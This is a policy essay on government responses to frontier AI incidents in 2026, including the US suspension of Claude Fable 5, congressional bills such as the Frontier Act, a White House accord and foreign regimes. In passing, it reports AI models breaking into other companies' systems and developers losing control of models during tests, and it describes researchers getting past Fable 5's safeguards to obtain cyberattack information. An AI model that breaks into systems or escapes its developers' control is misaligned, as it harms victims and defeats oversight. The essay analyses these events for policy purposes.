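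Trump was due to sign an executive order on preventing AI cyber threats on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, the former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June, nine days before Amodei published his proposal for binding tests.

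The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the National Security Agency to use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly gives no authority to require licences or permission for new models. Much of the rest concerns the government's own defences. Agencies must protect their networks better, hire more cybersecurity specialists, and set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate repairs to newly discovered flaws.

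The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, already had voluntary testing agreements with developers before the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooked these when it described the order as voluntary in form but the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. Still, the order involved the intelligence agencies and gave them deadlines.

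Participation is voluntary, so the order places little burden on the industry and is hard to call an overreaction. It could be an under-reaction if a company refuses to cooperate. If five of six leading developers hand over their models, officials learn nothing about the sixth, and a developer has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide. California Insider reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called Trump's acknowledgement of the threat good news but said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". His criticism understates the value of the cyber defence measures, which would be useful whichever model an attacker used.

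Officials were slow to carry out the order. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of July the government had shown AI companies a draft of the voluntary standards but had not published it. The administration was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

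### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

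Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the letter. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and also a competitor. One source suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

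The two sides disagree about what happened next. Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

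Anthropic argued that Amazon had found only a narrow way around the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension prevented very little harm, because withdrawing a model stops only the attacks that nobody could carry out with another model. Suppose attackers could do $100 million of damage with Fable 5 and $98 million with other models. Suspending Fable 5 would prevent at most $2 million of damage, and it would also take the model away from people who used it to repair software.

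This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted access to its product restored. Officials also had to decide before Anthropic had finished its comparison, and a credible company had just told them that the safeguards had failed. Suspending access for a few days while government experts checked would have been reasonable. But the suspension lasted eighteen days, was imposed without detailed reasons, and shut out a hospital in Toronto as well as a criminal in Moscow. On the available evidence, everything after the first few days was probably an overreaction.

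The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, agree procedures with the government for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Fortune quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

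OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. The administration was therefore influencing which models companies could release, and to whom, within a month of disclaiming any licensing system. This did not break its own order, because the disclaimer covers only powers created by the section on frontier models, and export controls rest on older, separate laws.

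*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. No federal law had been written for this situation, so officials used a power that sorts people by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether they are dangerous. This supports the case for preparing policy before a crisis. A law drafted earlier might have let officials restrict one function of the model or demand a test within 48 hours. Anthropic wants any such power to follow a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

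The government may also have had other motives. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over a military contract, and politicians can overreact on purpose, as Maor has pointed out. But the government also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, so a grudge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Bills in Congress and Trump's reply

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft law on AI on 4 June. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in six weeks later, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's part on catastrophic risk as the Frontier Act. They had published the draft before the disclosure, so they didn't improvise the bill in response to the break-in, although they had already seen what Mythos Preview could do.

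The Frontier Act would make frontier AI developers publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents, and submit to independent reviewers (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Commerce Department would license the reviewers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". For three years, the wider draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models.

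Legislators proposed several other bills that summer:

| Bill | Sponsors | Stage and date | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | Democrat | Introduced 21 July | Tests before release, voluntary reporting of incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Both parties | Introduced 23 July | Developers must be able to shut down advanced systems |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar | Announced 3 September | Permanent ban, with a temporary pause on advanced AI |
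| Stop Rogue AI Act | Both parties | Announced 9 September | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |

By September, a House committee had passed eleven bills containing most of the rest of Obernolte and Trahan's package, but the full House had not voted on any of them. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working with others to revive a bill that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. Congress had drafts ready, some of them years old, but didn't use them.

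On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with him. Two days later Trump replied on social media. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The House had one working week left before breaking for the midterm elections.

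One possible answer to Trump's question is that the executives were sincere. Another, which critics of Anthropic suspect, is that they expected to gain from the rules. Either way, the president heard the warning from the heads of several leading AI companies at once and rejected it. Early engagement had given him access to the best-informed people in the field, but he still did not believe them.

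### The White House accord

Two weeks after dismissing the calls for regulation, Trump signed a one-page agreement with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It says each company should control its models' risks, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to read the results (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. The leaders of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

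Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the message to the companies was to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The accord's outside audits could be useful, and it allows for its terms to become law later. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal safety controls when their models broke into other companies, so officials knew by September that such controls could fail. The accord looks like an under-reaction as the federal government's main answer to the summer's break-ins, because auditors whom the companies choose and can dismiss are a weak remedy.

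The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies by September. Its inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach probably didn't cause it. An investigation can lead to penalties but creates no new rules by itself.

### State laws

The binding American rules on frontier developers came from the states. California's transparency law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, before any of these incidents, so they are examples of the early preparation that Anthropic and others had asked for. Both laws are also moderate, which is consistent with the hope that legislators write better laws when there is no crisis.

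In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some federal funds from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some Republicans objected, including Florida governor Ron DeSantis. Five months later the Justice Department had set up a task force to do this, but the Commerce Department's list of laws to challenge had stalled.

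### The new Congress

In the November midterms the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

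Those ballot measures are the closest thing in 2026 to a popular backlash written into law. People have ordinary reasons to oppose a data centre, such as the price of electricity, so a restriction isn't necessarily excessive. But it does almost nothing to stop AI agents from breaking into computers, since a company can train the same model somewhere else. If fear of AI contributed to the result, some of that fear was misdirected.

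The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trahan has been reworking the Frontier Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The leaders can only make requests for now, but they will soon have the power to compel testimony.

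The Democrats will usually need 60 votes to pass a bill in the Senate, four more than they have. Trump can still veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, tax them or make them liable for harm, and predicts that many proposals will fail before the 2028 elections.

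Congress is also building some expertise. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise colleagues on how to respond. However, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from theirs.

By early December, Congress had not agreed on a frontier AI bill. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

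### Britain, the EU, Australia and China

Other governments did less that was new in 2026, largely because they followed plans they had made earlier.

| Government | Specialist body | Rules for frontier developers adopted before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI (2023, under another name) | No federal law; California and New York |
| Britain | AI Security Institute (2023) | No specific law |
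| European Union | AI Office (2024) | AI Act |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute (announced November 2025) | No specific law |
| China | Network of safety institutes (2025) | Security checks before many public releases |

Britain worked mainly through its institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026.

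Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later, just after the Hugging Face breach. The timing was a coincidence, since the law had set that date in 2024. The EU was also postponing its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, under a plan the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Fable 5 suspension caused more alarm in Europe than the model did. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

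Australia considered compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but in December 2025 it decided to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. The breach of its government portal came after that decision. A breach of one portal first requires repairs and an investigation, so it would be unreasonable to treat the lack of an emergency AI law as a failure.

Since 2023, China has required many generative AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, and amendments to its Cybersecurity Law that mention AI safety took effect in January 2026. It therefore already had a version of the clearance that the Trump administration considered in May and dropped. However, Chinese officials also use these checks to keep political criticism out of chatbots, a harm that a safety test does not have to cause.

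### Too slow, or already panicking?

Those who argue that governments were too slow can point out that Musk asked for a federal AI agency in 2017 and that the United States still had no binding federal law on frontier AI nine years later. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that companies could not be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily and that the next models would be more dangerous than Mythos.

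Other commentators already saw panic. A column in Townhall, a conservative website, warned that "panic-induced AI regulations" would protect the largest companies, ruin start-ups and help China. It noted that Amodei had been wrong about dates before, and argued that existing law might be enough. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expected the new members of Congress to want heavy-handed rules and welcomed Trump's veto as a reason for them to settle for lighter ones.

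The bills show what legislators might do after a worse incident, but neither side can cite them as proof of an overreaction, because a bill imposes no costs until it passes. Most are fairly modest. The Frontier Act consists largely of process rules, with one emergency power. A company that runs its model on its own servers could add a kill switch at little expense, but open-source developers could hardly comply with a requirement to have one.

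The emergency power in the Frontier Act deserves more scrutiny. It would let the commerce secretary decide when a catastrophic risk was imminent, and the current secretary has already withdrawn one model, Fable 5, over a flaw that Anthropic says other models shared. To prevent a repeat, legislators could require the secretary to publish reasons and compare the model with its rivals, and could end any suspension after a week unless a court extended it.

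Of these proposals, only the ban on superintelligence is drastic. As with MIRI's halt, whether it would be excessive depends mostly on how likely extinction is. Its wording is also vague. It would cover systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", but companies and regulators already disagree about which tasks a model must do to match people. The ban could therefore stop harmless products or let a dangerous one through.

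Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, says a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation, a reason that supporters of early engagement will recognise. But a pause is itself a drastic measure, and his argument makes sense only if it can be drafted well in a hurry.

The American government's policy swung between extremes within weeks, though both readings treat it as a single policy. In May the government considered compulsory clearance, on 2 June it ruled that out, and on 12 June it suspended a model worldwide. In September the president called the danger a hoax. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts swings of this kind. The government under-reacted in law, where it had years to prepare, and probably overreacted in the one case it handled as an emergency.

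### What difference expertise made

How prepared a government was explains little about whether its response was proportionate. Britain was well prepared and stayed calm, but so did Australia, whose institute was new. The one drastic act came from the United States, which had been testing models for nearly two years.

The comparison is also unfair to the Americans. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so the US government could stop a release worldwide with a letter, a power the British government didn't have. We don't know what British ministers would have done on 12 June if they had held that power and received the same call from Amazon. As with the countries that responded to Fukushima, five governments are too few to distinguish between explanations.

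CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension. Anthropic reports that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it isn't clear whether Lutnick consulted those testers before he sent the letter. Having experts in the department did not prevent an abrupt suspension, but it probably helped to end it, since CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong. Without such experts, the government would have had to take the company's word or keep the suspension in place.

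Experts may shorten an overreaction even when they cannot prevent it, which is a narrower benefit than early engagement is supposed to bring. To prevent one, they would need a rule requiring ministers to hear from them first, and a shared standard to apply. Anthropic admits that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a failed safeguard is, and that governments had no standard for when to act. It has since proposed scoring each technique for getting past safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find. Officials could have used these criteria on 12 June if someone had written them a year earlier.

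The suspension also exposed a weakness in Britain's approach. Its institute depends on voluntary access to American products and can lose that access suddenly. The suspension applied to all foreign nationals, which appeared to include the British experts who had just helped to test the model.

### Other explanations

Governments' behavior in 2026 may have had little to do with how well anyone had warned or prepared them. Ideology is another possible explanation, though only a partial one. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation before the incidents, as its order against state laws shows. In March 2026 it had also asked Congress for laws on children's safety, electricity prices and copyright, and for national rules in place of state ones, with little about catastrophic risk. But Mythos Preview changed the administration's thinking, at least for a while. Ideology can't explain why the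 administration considered compulsory clearance in May or suspended Fable 5 in June.

Industry pressure fits the events of May better. Trump postponed the order after technology leaders called him, and later signed a weaker version. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the change to concern about American competitiveness, which the callers would probably have raised too. But in September several of the most prominent executives asked for a slower pace and did not get it, so companies seem to have had more success when they asked Trump to do less.

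Rivalry with China was a respectable reason for the administration's restraint, and the administration probably believed it, but did not act on it consistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A government whose main fear was that China would catch up would have been slower to approve those sales. In June, rivalry was also a reason for more control, because officials worried that Chinese or Russian agencies might misuse American models.

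Elections may have mattered more than any briefing. Officials learned what the models could do several months before politicians acted. Republican leaders showed little urgency before November, when many voters said that AI had influenced their choice. Since then, Democrats have promised investigations and legislation, and some Republicans have joined proposals to slow AI development. This pattern resembles the finding that voters reward relief after a disaster more than preparation before it.

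The harm was also small. The victims of the July break-ins were mostly technology companies, and most people noticed no disruption to their lives, unlike the drivers who queued for petrol in 2021. A government can reasonably respond mildly to a mild incident, and the definition of under-reaction has to allow for that. But officials also knew that two leading developers had lost control of models during tests, and that more capable models were on the way. Their restraint was reasonable if they expected the next incident to be about as harmless, but much less so if they believed the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, who on 30 June compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.
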